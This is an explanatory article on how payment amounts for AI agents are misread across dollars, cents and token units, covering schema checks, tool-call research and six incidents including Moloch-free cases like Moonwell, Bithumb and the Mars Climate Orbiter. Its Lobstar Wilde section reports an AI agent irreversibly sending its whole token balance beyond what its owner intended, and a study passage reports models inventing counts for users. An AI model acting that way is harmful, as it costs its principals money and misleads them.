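When a buyer approves a payment of $50.00, the tool that makes the payment usually receives a bare number and a separate currency code. To recover the $50.00, the tool must read the number by the same rule the agent used to write it. Agents encounter several such rules, and the message seldom includes the one that was used.

### One payment, three numbers

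The amount is 50.00 in major units. *Monetary fields*, the record of a design decision, explains why a software team chose to send amounts as text, such as "100.50", next to a currency code from the ISO 4217 standard. The team argues that people can read such an amount without documentation, and notes that PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Wallet use the same format.

AP2 uses minor units for payments, so a mandate for $50.00 would give the amount in cents: `{"amount": 5000, "currency": "USD"}`. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) defines monetary amounts the same way. A sample UCP checkout lists a widget at 2500, and two widgets come to 5000 before tax.

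An agent paying $50.00 through x402, a protocol for paying over the web, may write the amount as 50000000. The x402 specification requires amounts in atomic units, the smallest indivisible amounts of a digital token, written as text. USDC, a common token whose price tracks the dollar, has six decimal places, so one token is written as 1000000, according to the developer documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain on which x402 runs. A server requests payment by replying with status code 402 ("payment required") and a list of ways to pay. The developers of x402 launched it in May 2025 and reported more than 100 million payments within months.

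Some documentation omits the scale of an amount. Shopify describes the amount in one of its money types only as "The price amount", a number. From that description, 5000 could mean $50 or $5,000. According to Stripe, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, another standard for purchases by agents, requires a lowercase currency code, so it uses `usd` where AP2 and UCP use `USD`. Neither spelling shows whether the amount is in dollars or cents.

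When the agent and the tool use different rules, the error is a power of ten. Let *w* be the number of decimal places in the unit the agent writes and *r* the number in the unit the tool reads, which is 0 for dollars, 2 for cents and 6 for USDC. The tool pays 10^(*w* − *r*) times the intended amount. For a $50.00 payment, that gives six possible mistakes:

| Number sent | Agent means | Tool reads | Amount paid | Error |
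|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dollars | Cents | $0.50 | 100 times too small |
| 50 | Dollars | Atomic units | $0.00005 | 1,000,000 times too small |
| 5000 | Cents | Dollars | $5,000 | 100 times too large |
| 5000 | Cents | Atomic units | $0.005 | 10,000 times too small |
| 50000000 | Atomic units | Cents | $500,000 | 10,000 times too large |
| 50000000 | Atomic units | Dollars | $50,000,000 | 1,000,000 times too large |

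The hundredfold errors are probably more dangerous than the biggest ones. They are harder to notice, because many things do cost 50 cents or $5,000. The biggest errors are less likely to cause a loss, because few buyers have $50 million to lose and a seller who receives a fraction of a cent won't ship the goods.

Tokens with 18 decimal places widen the range further. Fifty such tokens are 50000000000000000000 atomic units, which a program that assumed six decimal places would read as 50 trillion tokens. Amounts this long are safer sent as text, because many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is exact only up to about nine quadrillion.

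The asset field in an x402 payment can hold either a token's address or an ISO 4217 code for an ordinary currency. But the specification defines the amount in "atomic token units", and a dollar in a bank account isn't a token, so the unit for a dollar payment is unclear. It is probably cents. If so, an agent reading a server's list of payment options might find 50000000 in a token entry and 5000 in a dollar entry, both for $50.00.

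A field's meaning can change even when its unit stays the same. In the first version of x402, the amount field was called `maxAmountRequired`. x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog* explains that the developers renamed it `amount` because the old name did not suit every payment scheme, and each scheme now defines what the amount means. It is the price in the `exact` scheme and the maximum charge in the `upto` scheme. An agent that confused the two could read the number and unit correctly and still tell its principal that a service costs $50.00 when it usually costs $3.

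### What 5000 means in yen and dinars

A minor unit isn't always a hundredth. ISO 4217 gives each currency an exponent, *e*, and a number *n* of minor units is worth *n*/10^*e* of the main unit. UCP lists the exponent as 2 for US dollars, 0 for Japanese yen and 3 for Kuwaiti dinars. The same 5000 therefore has three meanings:

| Currency | Exponent | Meaning of 5000 | If the reader divides by 100 |
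|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 0 | 5,000 yen | 50 yen, 100 times too small |
| US dollar | 2 | 50.00 dollars | 50.00 dollars, correct |
| Kuwaiti dinar | 3 | 5.000 dinars | 50 dinars, 10 times too large |

An agent can make the same mistake when it writes an amount. If it always multiplies by 100, it sends 500000 for a purchase of 5,000 yen, and the shop charges 500,000 yen. For a purchase of 5 dinars it sends 500, and the shop charges half a dinar.

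A specification's wording can encourage misreadings. In January 2026, UCP (2026) described its amount format as "Minor units (cents)", which misleads developers about yen, a currency with no minor unit. The April version spells out the currency exponents, which give the number of decimal places. AP2 refers to ISO 4217 for payments, but its definition of a price limit still explains minor units as cents.

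The message doesn't include the exponent, so both programs have to look it up, and a program whose currency table is incomplete may fall back on 2. The mistake would not appear in any test that used only dollars, euros or pounds.

A price can also change meaning when its currency code is missing. UCP lets an agent filter a shop's catalogue by price and recommends sending a preferred currency with the filter, because the currency determines what the filter's numbers mean. If the agent leaves it out, the merchant chooses the currency. An American in Tokyo who wants something under $50.00 might then get everything under 5,000 yen. The prices in the reply include a currency code, so careful software could catch the mismatch before buying anything.

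### Pounds, kilograms and bananas

Amounts of goods need units too. In a version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* dated 25 August 2026, each item in the message can have a `quantity_unit` with a code, such as `LBR` for pounds or `KGM` for kilograms, and a scale, which is the number of decimal places. With `LBR` and a scale of 2, a quantity of 150 means 1.50 pounds.

In one of its examples, a shop sells bananas at 79 cents a pound and a buyer orders 1.50 pounds. The shop calculates 79 × 150 × 10⁻² = 118.5 cents and rounds this to $1.19. Software that ignored the 10⁻² scale would calculate $118.50. Software that also ignored the unit would treat the order as 150 bananas.

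In another example, an agent's platform wrongly treats a supplier's fasteners as sold by the pound, when the supplier sells them by the kilogram. The platform orders 275 hundredths of a pound (2.75 pounds). UCP forbids either side from silently converting the quantity. The supplier can change the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, or reject the request and state the correct unit.

The agent may also leave out the unit, and the supplier then applies its own. The same 275 then means 2.75 kilograms, more than twice what the agent wanted. At the example's price of $12.99 a kilogram, the bill rises from $16.24 to $35.72. The supplier has to include the unit in its reply, so the platform can still catch the error by checking it.

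This is a good design, but it isn't used for money. In the fastener example, the price is 1299. To read it correctly, a program needs a currency code from another part of the message and an exponent from outside the message.

### What a JSON Schema can check

Suppose a payment tool has these two fields in its schema:

```json
"amount": {
  "type": "integer",
  "minimum": 1,
  "maximum": 100000,
  "description": "Payment amount in cents"
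},
"currency": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["USD", "CAD"]
}
```

A validator is a program that compares a call with the schema. It can check that the amount is a whole number between 1 and 100,000 and that the currency is one of the two listed under `enum`, JSON Schema's keyword for allowed values. For text fields, a schema can require a pattern of characters or a standard format, such as a date. But JSON Schema has no keyword for units. The validator ignores the description, so only a person or a language model can act on the word "cents" there.

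If the agent reads the field as dollars and sends 50, the call passes and the buyer pays 50 cents. The type check would reject 49.99 because it is not a whole number, but it accepts even 50.00, which JSON Schema counts as a whole number. A faulty agent could therefore get an error on most prices and send the wrong amount without an error only when the price is in whole dollars.

A range limit helps when the correct values are close together. It catches every hundredfold error only if the largest allowed value is less than 100 times the smallest. A car park that charges $1 to $20 could allow 100 to 2,000 cents and would reject any amount an agent wrote in dollars. An online shop that sells both stickers and laptops needs a much wider range, and most of these errors would fall within it.

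A schema can catch some unit errors when amounts are written as text in major units. It can require digits, a decimal point and exactly two more digits, so "50.00" passes but "5000" and "50000000" don't. An agent that sends cents by mistake gets an error, unless it writes "5000.00". The pattern would be wrong for yen and dinars, though a schema can make it depend on the currency. Unit errors are harder to catch in text in atomic units, such as an x402 amount. The keywords for minimum and maximum have no effect on it because they apply only to numbers, and a pattern can check little beyond how many digits it has.

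A tool's developer could also add a required field whose only allowed value is `cent`. The agent would have to write that word next to its number, which might lead a model that was about to send dollars to correct itself. The validator would still check only that the word matches the schema, not that the number is in cents.

### Putting units into schemas

A more general remedy is a standard keyword for units. Vasters (2026), in *JSON Structure*, proposes several in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They extend JSON Structure, a schema language separate from JSON Schema. The temperature setting for a vaccine refrigerator could have this definition:

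```json
{ "type": "number", "ucumUnit": "Cel" }
```

Some healthcare and scientific systems use the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), in which `Cel` means degrees Celsius and `[degF]` means degrees Fahrenheit. The separate codes avoid the ambiguity of the word "degrees". Capitalization also matters, because `mg` means milligram and `Mg` means megagram, which is a billion times heavier.

The draft also has a `unit` keyword for familiar symbols and a `currency` keyword for ISO 4217 codes. Familiar symbols can be less exact than UCUM codes. For example, the draft lists `gal` for gallons, which a British reader may take for the larger imperial gallon, while UCUM has separate codes for US and imperial gallons. A schema can include both `unit` and `ucumUnit`, and the draft recommends, but doesn't require, that they agree. If they don't, a program that supports UCUM and one that doesn't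 could read the same number in different units.

All of these keywords are annotations, so validators don't reject values because of them and must ignore them if they don't support them. If an agent sent 41 to the refrigerator, assuming the unit was Fahrenheit, the number would still pass. The keywords would help by letting software read the unit and convert the value, and by putting the unit in a predictable place so that models don't have to search a paragraph for it.

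The proposal helps less with money. A field with `"currency": "USD"` could still represent $50 as either 50 or 5000, because Vasters provides no keyword for minor units or scale. The schema also fixes the currency, while many payment tools let it vary between calls.

The keywords are far from being a standard. The IETF listed the December 2025 version of *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2025) as an individual submission with no publication stream. The June 2026 version expires on 11 December unless a new one replaces it. Developers who use JSON Schema can already add their own `unit` keyword, but ordinary validators will ignore it.

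### How many rules are only in prose

The audit by Li and colleagues found machine-checkable constraints on only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters. The most common constraint was a list of allowed values, at 7.5% of parameters, followed by a pattern or format at 6.6%. Only 1.1% had a numeric range. Because many of the parameters hold text, the share of numeric fields with a range must be higher, but it is probably still low.

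Descriptions don't always supply what the schema leaves out, since 29.4% of the parameters had no description. In 40.1% of the 2,501 documents, at least one rule appeared in a description but not in the schema. The researchers found these rules with a program that searched the descriptions for lists of values, numeric limits and formats. It did not search for units, so the audit can't show how many amount fields specify cents only in their descriptions.

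Li and colleagues ran the same audit on 469 endpoints (single API operations) that customers can reach through Monid, a company that gives agents access to many vendors' data services. Fewer of these endpoints, 20.9%, had a rule only in prose. But lists of allowed values that appeared only in prose were eight times as common per parameter, at 2.4% against 0.3%. The researchers suspect the reason is that software generates many public API documents directly from program code, which already contains the lists, while people write descriptions for agents by hand. If they are right, tools made for agents may be more likely than ordinary APIs to list allowed values only in prose.

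### What servers do with a wrong value

The researchers then tested what happens when a call breaks a rule. For each parameter they sent a basic call without it, a call with a correct value and calls with altered values. The alterations imitated mistakes a language model might make, such as `english` for `en`, a number written as text or a misspelled parameter name. They compared the number of results and the first five rows:

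- If the altered call got the same answer as the correct one, the server had understood it.
- If it got the same answer as the call without the parameter, the server had discarded the value.
- If it got no results although the correct call got some, the server had searched for something that didn't exist in its data.
- If it got any other answer, the server had taken the value to mean something else.

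One study scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Excluding the calls that servers still interpreted correctly, all 111 calls involving a machine-checkable rule produced an error. Where the rule was written only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed silently.

The perfect score mostly confirms that a validator enforces the schema it has, because in 110 of the 111 cases the error came from Monid's own validator and the call never reached the vendor. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they show that vendors' software usually accepted unchecked values and returned a normal-looking response.

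Monid's validator also returned more useful errors than the vendors did. It named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, so an agent could correct its call. The vendors' 14 error messages all amounted to "invalid input". An agent that gets such a message about an amount wouldn't know whether to change the scale, the currency or something else.

These figures don't give a rate for APIs in general, because Li and colleagues used only services that look up information and cost at most two cents a call. They also excluded 42 parameters whose correct value had no visible effect on the results. Some servers may discard those parameters every time, so the true rate of silent failure could be higher.

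### Twelve models and a missing list

In the next experiment, twelve language models used some of these services for ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies. One service had a parameter for a person's department, with the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The server accepted 18 terms, but the description gave only that one. In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a term that the server didn't accept. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

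Li and colleagues then moved the accepted terms into the schema as an `enum` and changed nothing else. Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The change worked for every model that reliably called the tool, regardless of its size or price. Across all tests with an `enum`, models still sent a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls, which a validator could have caught.

Without the list, the models rarely recovered. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. For information security staff they tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the server's term was `it`. One model dropped the department filter and received more than 42 million unfiltered records. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, though often with some doubt, and in 12% it made up a number.

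The models did much better where the missing values belonged to a public standard. One service didn't list the accepted values for its language parameter, and full language names returned nothing, yet every model sent the standard codes, such as `en` and `fr`. Currency codes are also a public standard, so models can probably write `USD` without help. But no standard settles whether an `amount` of $50 is written as 50 or 5000, and payment protocols differ.

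*SilentProbe* tested vocabularies and formats much more than units. None of its ten kinds of alteration replaced dollars with cents or Celsius with Fahrenheit, and none of its calls moved money. Its repair doesn't transfer directly to payments, because a schema can't list every correct payment the way it can list every department. A tool could offer a choice of units, such as `cent` and `dollar`, and convert the amount itself. That would probably help for the same reason the department list did, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

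When researchers showed models all 20 of a service's parameters, two models in every call filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as a page marker from an earlier search, while five others never did. A model that fills every field it sees would also fill an optional currency or unit field, whether or not the principal had mentioned one.

All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They point out that the results are unflattering to Monid's vendors and that the public audit doesn't depend on Monid's services. But the results are also a good reason to put a validator between agents and vendors, which is part of what Monid provides. The researchers have released their code and an identifier for every call, so others can check the measurements.

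### When a field has an unexpected name

Field names can also affect what a model does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks while changing the tools' names, descriptions and arguments. The two models they studied most closely, each with eight or nine billion parameters, chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in about 20% of tasks with the original names. When an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the right one, this rose to about 50%. For four stronger models, the rate rose from 4–9% to 20–31%.

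In the tests with renamed arguments, the two smaller models got an argument wrong 24% to 28% of the time even when they picked the right tool. When the researchers asked models to write calls without seeing a schema, the models tended to reuse the same argument names. Errors were more common when a tool's real arguments conflicted with those names.

Models may have default units in the same way, for example if they have mostly seen a field called `amount` hold cents. Qi and colleagues did not test this, and in their data the habit affected argument values less than argument names. Still, the possibility is a reason to be careful about a change like x402's, which replaces a specific field name with a general one.

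### Valid calls that are still wrong

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes interface misuse, where a call breaks the tool's contract, for example by leaving out a required field, from semantic misuse, where a call satisfies the contract but doesn't suit the task. A better schema should reduce interface misuse, but it may do little about semantic misuse.

They gave a model eight software-debugging tasks with three versions of the same tools. One version described the rules in ordinary prose, another used JSON Schema, and the last used JSON Schema with detailed error messages. A program generated the prose and the schemas from one source, so every version contained the same information. Each run allowed 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The detailed error messages made no difference to the averages, so the two schema versions share a column:

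| Average number per run | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls (interface misuse) | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't suit the task (semantic misuse) | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

Interface misuse fell by almost a third, and semantic misuse more than tripled. A run allowed seven steps on average, and the model wasted nearly all of them under every version. These totals suggest that when a schema prevented an invalid call, the model usually used the step for a valid but useless one, rather than that schemas made it worse at choosing what to do.

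The model never completed a task, so the experiment can't show whether schemas help agents succeed. It had only half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, and Sigdel and Baral limit their claims to that one model. Their category of semantic misuse is also broad enough to include choosing the wrong tool and repeating a failed search. None of the tasks involved money.

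A payment of 50 cents in place of $50.00 would still belong in that category, because 50 is a valid value for the field. An agent that made a well-formed payment call would also get no error message prompting it to reconsider. When an amount is misread, it is better for the call to be rejected, because the principal still has the money.

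## What happened when such errors reached real systems?

Six documented incidents show what can happen when a system acts on a misread value. Two involved AI, both in February 2026: an agent gave away far more digital tokens than intended, and a lending service published a wrong price using code that an AI model had helped write. In the other four, people or conventional software made the mistake, at a cryptocurrency exchange, a bank, a hospital and a space agency. Those four are relevant to agents because public inquiries and a doctor's book recorded which checks ran and why they missed the error.

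### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, a software developer, built an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and permission to trade. Strangers soon created a digital token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people begged the agent for money online, it sometimes bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to them. One of them asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then sent everything in the wallet, about 52.4 million tokens.

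Accounts differ on what Pash had authorized. Writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he recalls telling the agent to have fun and do whatever it wanted, while ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he asked it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Either instruction left the agent free to make transfers, but Pash did not intend it to give away the whole balance, which it did by accident.

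Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the transfer to a decimal error, saying the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,000. Pash blames a crash. The agent's only record of its 52 million tokens was the history of its current conversation. When a tool call with a name over the 200-character limit entered that history, the language model's provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts to disk before a long conversation is shortened, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed giving tokens away but did not recover the size of its balance. After buying the tokens for the gift, it checked the wallet, found 52 million and assumed it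 had just bought them all.

The arithmetic gives the decimal theory some support. A thousandth of the tokens would have been worth about $250 at Finance Magnates' value for the transfer, about $250,000, and $450 at Pash's value of $450,000. The intended $300 lies between the two. But a decimal error could have produced almost any number, and it would be a strange coincidence if it produced exactly the contents of the wallet. Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything, and ForkLog also describes the transfer as all the agent's tokens. Someone could have arrived at the figure of 52,439 by dividing the amount sent by a thousand.

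The evidence therefore favors the lost session as the explanation, though it depends on a developer's account of his own logs. Edge & Node's *The 450000 lesson no one asked for*, a post on a software company's blog, raises the possibility that the episode was marketing. The token's price rose by more than 30% as the story spread. Anyone can look up the transfer on the blockchain, but the blockchain doesn't record what the agent took the balance to be.

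There was no limit on the size of a transfer, so there was no size check to fail. A shortage of buyers contained the damage, since the recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000. Pash had received the tokens for nothing, and the publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

The agent misunderstood what the number counted, though it read the value and unit correctly. A schema that specified the token's unit would therefore not have helped, but comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have, as Pash points out.

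### Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on smart contracts. Borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low relative to the loan, anyone may liquidate it by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral in return. Liquidation depends on an oracle, a data feed that supplies the contracts with each token's price.

In February 2026 Moonwell executed an approved proposal that set the price feed for cbETH, a token that represents ether (the currency of Ethereum) and is worth slightly more than one ether. The price in dollars should have been

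cbETH/USD = cbETH/ETH × ETH/USD.

According to *Moonwell* (2026), an article in Rekt, which covers cryptocurrency losses, the code left out the second factor. The oracle published the ratio, about 1.12, and the contracts read it as $1.12. The token was worth about $2,200, so the price was too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

Nobody had tampered with the system, the proposal had been approved, the contracts ran it as written, and 1.12 was the correct ratio. But loans backed by plenty of cbETH now appeared to have almost no collateral. Automated traders that watch for such openings repaid small amounts of debt and took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the market price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining collateral didn't cover. Its risk manager limited the damage by lowering the cap on borrowing, but Rekt reports that the chaos lasted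 only four minutes, which is little time for a person to notice a wrong price and act on it.

The code change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but that doesn't establish who wrote the faulty formula or how carefully anyone reviewed it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes an earlier wrong price at Moonwell, in November 2025, that left almost $3.7 million in bad debt. Rekt counts three oracle failures there in just over four months, with total bad debt of about $7.8 million.

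Given this history, AI authorship alone is a weak explanation. A service that compared each new price with the previous one would have stopped a fall of more than 99.9%, whoever had written the code. A type check on the formula might also have caught the error, because a ratio of two tokens is not a dollar amount.

### Bithumb

In the same month, Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, made a much larger error that did not involve AI. On 6 February, it was paying out promotional cash prizes totaling 620,000 won (about $426). Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, reports that an employee entered bitcoin instead of won. The exchange credited its customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion.

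Insurance Journal's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (2026) reports that Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins, fewer than it paid out, and that its balance updates lagged by about 24 hours. The payout existed only as entries in the exchange's own ledger, but customers could sell the bitcoins credited to them.

Two checks should have prevented this. One compares a payout with the exchange's holdings, but Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had applied it to this payment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb CEO Lee Jaewon Says He Sincerely Apologizes to the Public*. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that he admitted Bithumb had left out the other, approval by several people, during a system upgrade. When a lawmaker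 asked whether the same mistake could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins, nearly half of all that can ever exist, he agreed that it could.

Some recipients started selling, and bitcoin's price fell by 17%, according to Reuters' *South Korea crypto exchange Bithumb says system flaws led to $40 billion* (2026). Bithumb restricted trading and withdrawals for the affected customers within 35 minutes. Reuters had earlier reported 695 affected customers, whereas Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, gives 249 recipients. Most of the bitcoins had stayed inside the exchange, so Bithumb could reverse the entries, and it recovered 618,212 bitcoins almost immediately.

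The sources disagree about how many bitcoins were still missing. Financial News reports 1,788 and values them at 13 billion won. But 620,000 bitcoins were worth about 60 trillion won, or roughly 97 million won each, so 1,788 would have been worth about 173 billion won. According to the Yonhap figures, 125 were still missing, worth about 12 billion won. Most likely customers sold 1,788 bitcoins and Bithumb recovered all but 125 of them. Bithumb covered the shortfall from its own assets and paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

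South Korea's Financial Services Commission then inspected the five largest exchanges. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their ledgers with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours. They must now do so every five minutes, with an automatic halt if the two differ greatly. The regulator also requires software that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity doesn't match the original plan, and a second person must check the input.

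Comparing a payment with the plan addresses a misread unit more directly than a limit based on the exchange's holdings. Such a limit would have stopped the payment of 620,000 bitcoins but allowed one of 40,000, even though the prizes were worth less than a hundredth of one bitcoin.

### Citigroup

Bithumb's employee could act without anyone else checking. A Citigroup trader in London sent the order despite receiving hundreds of warnings.

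On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at a bank wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. On the order screen, the trader could enter the size of a basket of shares as a value in the Notional field or as a number of share index units in the Quantity field. The trader typed 58 million into Quantity. One unit of the index was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems almost minute by minute.

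The trader did check the size of the basket. A field on the screen was supposed to multiply the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the data feed for that price was down, and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks, which traders could not override. These cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, out of 349 share orders in total. The trader overrode the remaining warnings with one click. One warning concerned the total value of the basket, but because the price feed was down, it stated only that the system couldn't find the value. The last pop-up showed the correct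 total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Some later controls worked. Seven more orders failed because markets were closed or data was missing, and the trading algorithm suspended 242 others while it was executing them. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day, which probably prevented a much larger loss. Human monitoring worked less well. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't escalate them. When the market fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

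The trader caught the mistake about 11 minutes after placing the order, when a separate risk system showed that the desk had sold far more than it should have and that the figure was growing quickly. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

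The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the London desk added one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. That limit is 69 times the intended $58 million, so a basket ten times too large would still pass.

The PRA criticized the bank for testing its trading systems one at a time and never testing how an order moved from one to the next. This matters more for agents, which usually work across several systems. An agent in the trader's place could have read all 711 warnings, but if it had been told to confirm the order by checking the same field, it would have found the same reassuring number.

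### An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

Medicine has stronger habits of double-checking than most fields. In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia was at the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He took an antibiotic called Septra because he had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructed what happened next in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

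A doctor wanted to order 160 milligrams of the antibiotic, which is one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, about 38.6 kg, and produced an order for 38½ tablets.

The doctor signed the order electronically. The hospital did not let any order go directly from a doctor to a nurse. In *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter describes the pharmacist whose job was to approve this order, and who did approve it. According to an outline of Wachter's articles about the case, *The Overdose*, part of the explanation is that computer alerts were so common that doctors and pharmacists had learned to ignore them.

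The nurse who received the tablets scanned their barcodes, and the computer confirmed that the number matched the order, but the order itself was wrong. The unwrapped tablets filled half a cup, and the boy swallowed them all. According to WGBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the nurse later told Wachter she had thought what a good kid he was to take so many pills, and she started to cry when she heard herself say it.

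Nothing stopped this error before it did harm. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports that the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body just after midnight. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's investigation found many faults in its systems. The hospital let Wachter publish the story so others could learn from it.

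Someone who saw half a cup of pills on a kitchen table would probably have asked about it, but the nurse had a reason not to, because the doctor, the pharmacist and the computer had all apparently confirmed the dose. An extra check can make people less careful if they believe it covers more than it does, and a valid signature on an agent's payment could have the same effect.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

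The errors described so far were very large, and most caused their damage within minutes or hours. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter to a much smaller error that continued for months.

The spacecraft launched in December 1998. On the way to Mars, it occasionally had to fire small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that control which way it points. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software from the contractor Lockheed Martin calculated the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and wrote it to a file. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the file to work out the spacecraft's path.

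The software wrote the file in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. An impulse of 10 pound-seconds is about 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigators' software read it as 10 newton-seconds and so underestimated the push by a factor of about 4.45. Each mistake was small, but there were many of them because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight kept turning the spacecraft and the thrusters had to correct for it.

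NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) says that navigators couldn't use the files for the first four months of the flight because of format errors. The wrong units began to reach the navigation software in April 1999, only after engineers had fixed the format. Schema validation can miss this kind of error because a correctly formatted file can still contain values in the wrong units.

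The specification stated the units, so this was a translation error. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end-to-end against the specification. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a summary for its own staff, puts much of the blame on this lack of testing.

The navigators also had several chances to notice the error during the flight. Within a week of using the corrected files, they could see that something was wrong with the thruster data. But they tracked the spacecraft mainly by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows movement toward or away from Earth, and most of the push was sideways. They discussed the discrepancies by email but did not file a formal problem report. The spacecraft's software used metric units correctly and sent its own calculations to Earth. Comparing these with the tracking data might have exposed the error,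 but the navigators didn't learn that the calculations existed until long after launch.

The last planned course correction, on 15 September, was meant to bring the spacecraft to within 226 km of Mars. During the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km. The team discussed an emergency maneuver to raise its path but hadn't prepared one. Investigators later calculated that the spacecraft had passed at 57 km. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into orbit around the Sun. Engineers identified the unit error six days after losing contact. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* puts the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

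### How the six compare

| Case | Misreading | Size of error | Check that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Wrong field: the whole balance taken for the latest purchase | About 800 to 1,500 times too large, depending on the token's price | No limit on transfers |
| Moonwell, 2026 | Unit: a ratio to ether read as a price in dollars | Nearly 2,000 times too small | Approval of the proposal; no comparison with the earlier price |
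| Bithumb, 2026 | Currency: bitcoin entered for won | About 97 million times too large | Approval by several people and comparison with holdings, neither applied |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Wrong field: a value entered as a quantity | About 7,700 times too large | Warnings that the trader could override; no limit on the whole basket |
| San Francisco hospital, 2013 | Unit: milligrams read as milligrams per kilogram | 38½ times too large | Alerts and the pharmacist's approval; the barcode scan checked only the order |
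| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Unit: pound-seconds read as newton-seconds | 4.45 times too small | Testing against the specification; follow-up of discrepancies |

The digits were correct in every case. The trader meant 58 million, the exchange meant 620,000, the doctor meant 160, and the orbiter's impulses were accurate in pounds. Asking them to confirm the number would have achieved little unless the screen also showed what the number stood for. The last pop-up at Citigroup did show that, but the trader had just overridden hundreds of warnings and clicked through this one too.

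The size of an error also doesn't reliably predict the damage it does. Bithumb's was by far the largest but one of the cheapest to repair, because the exchange controlled the ledger and could take most of the bitcoins back, while the smallest error destroyed a spacecraft. How soon someone noticed and whether they could still undo the action mattered more. When an agent pays through a blockchain, usually nobody can reverse the transfer.

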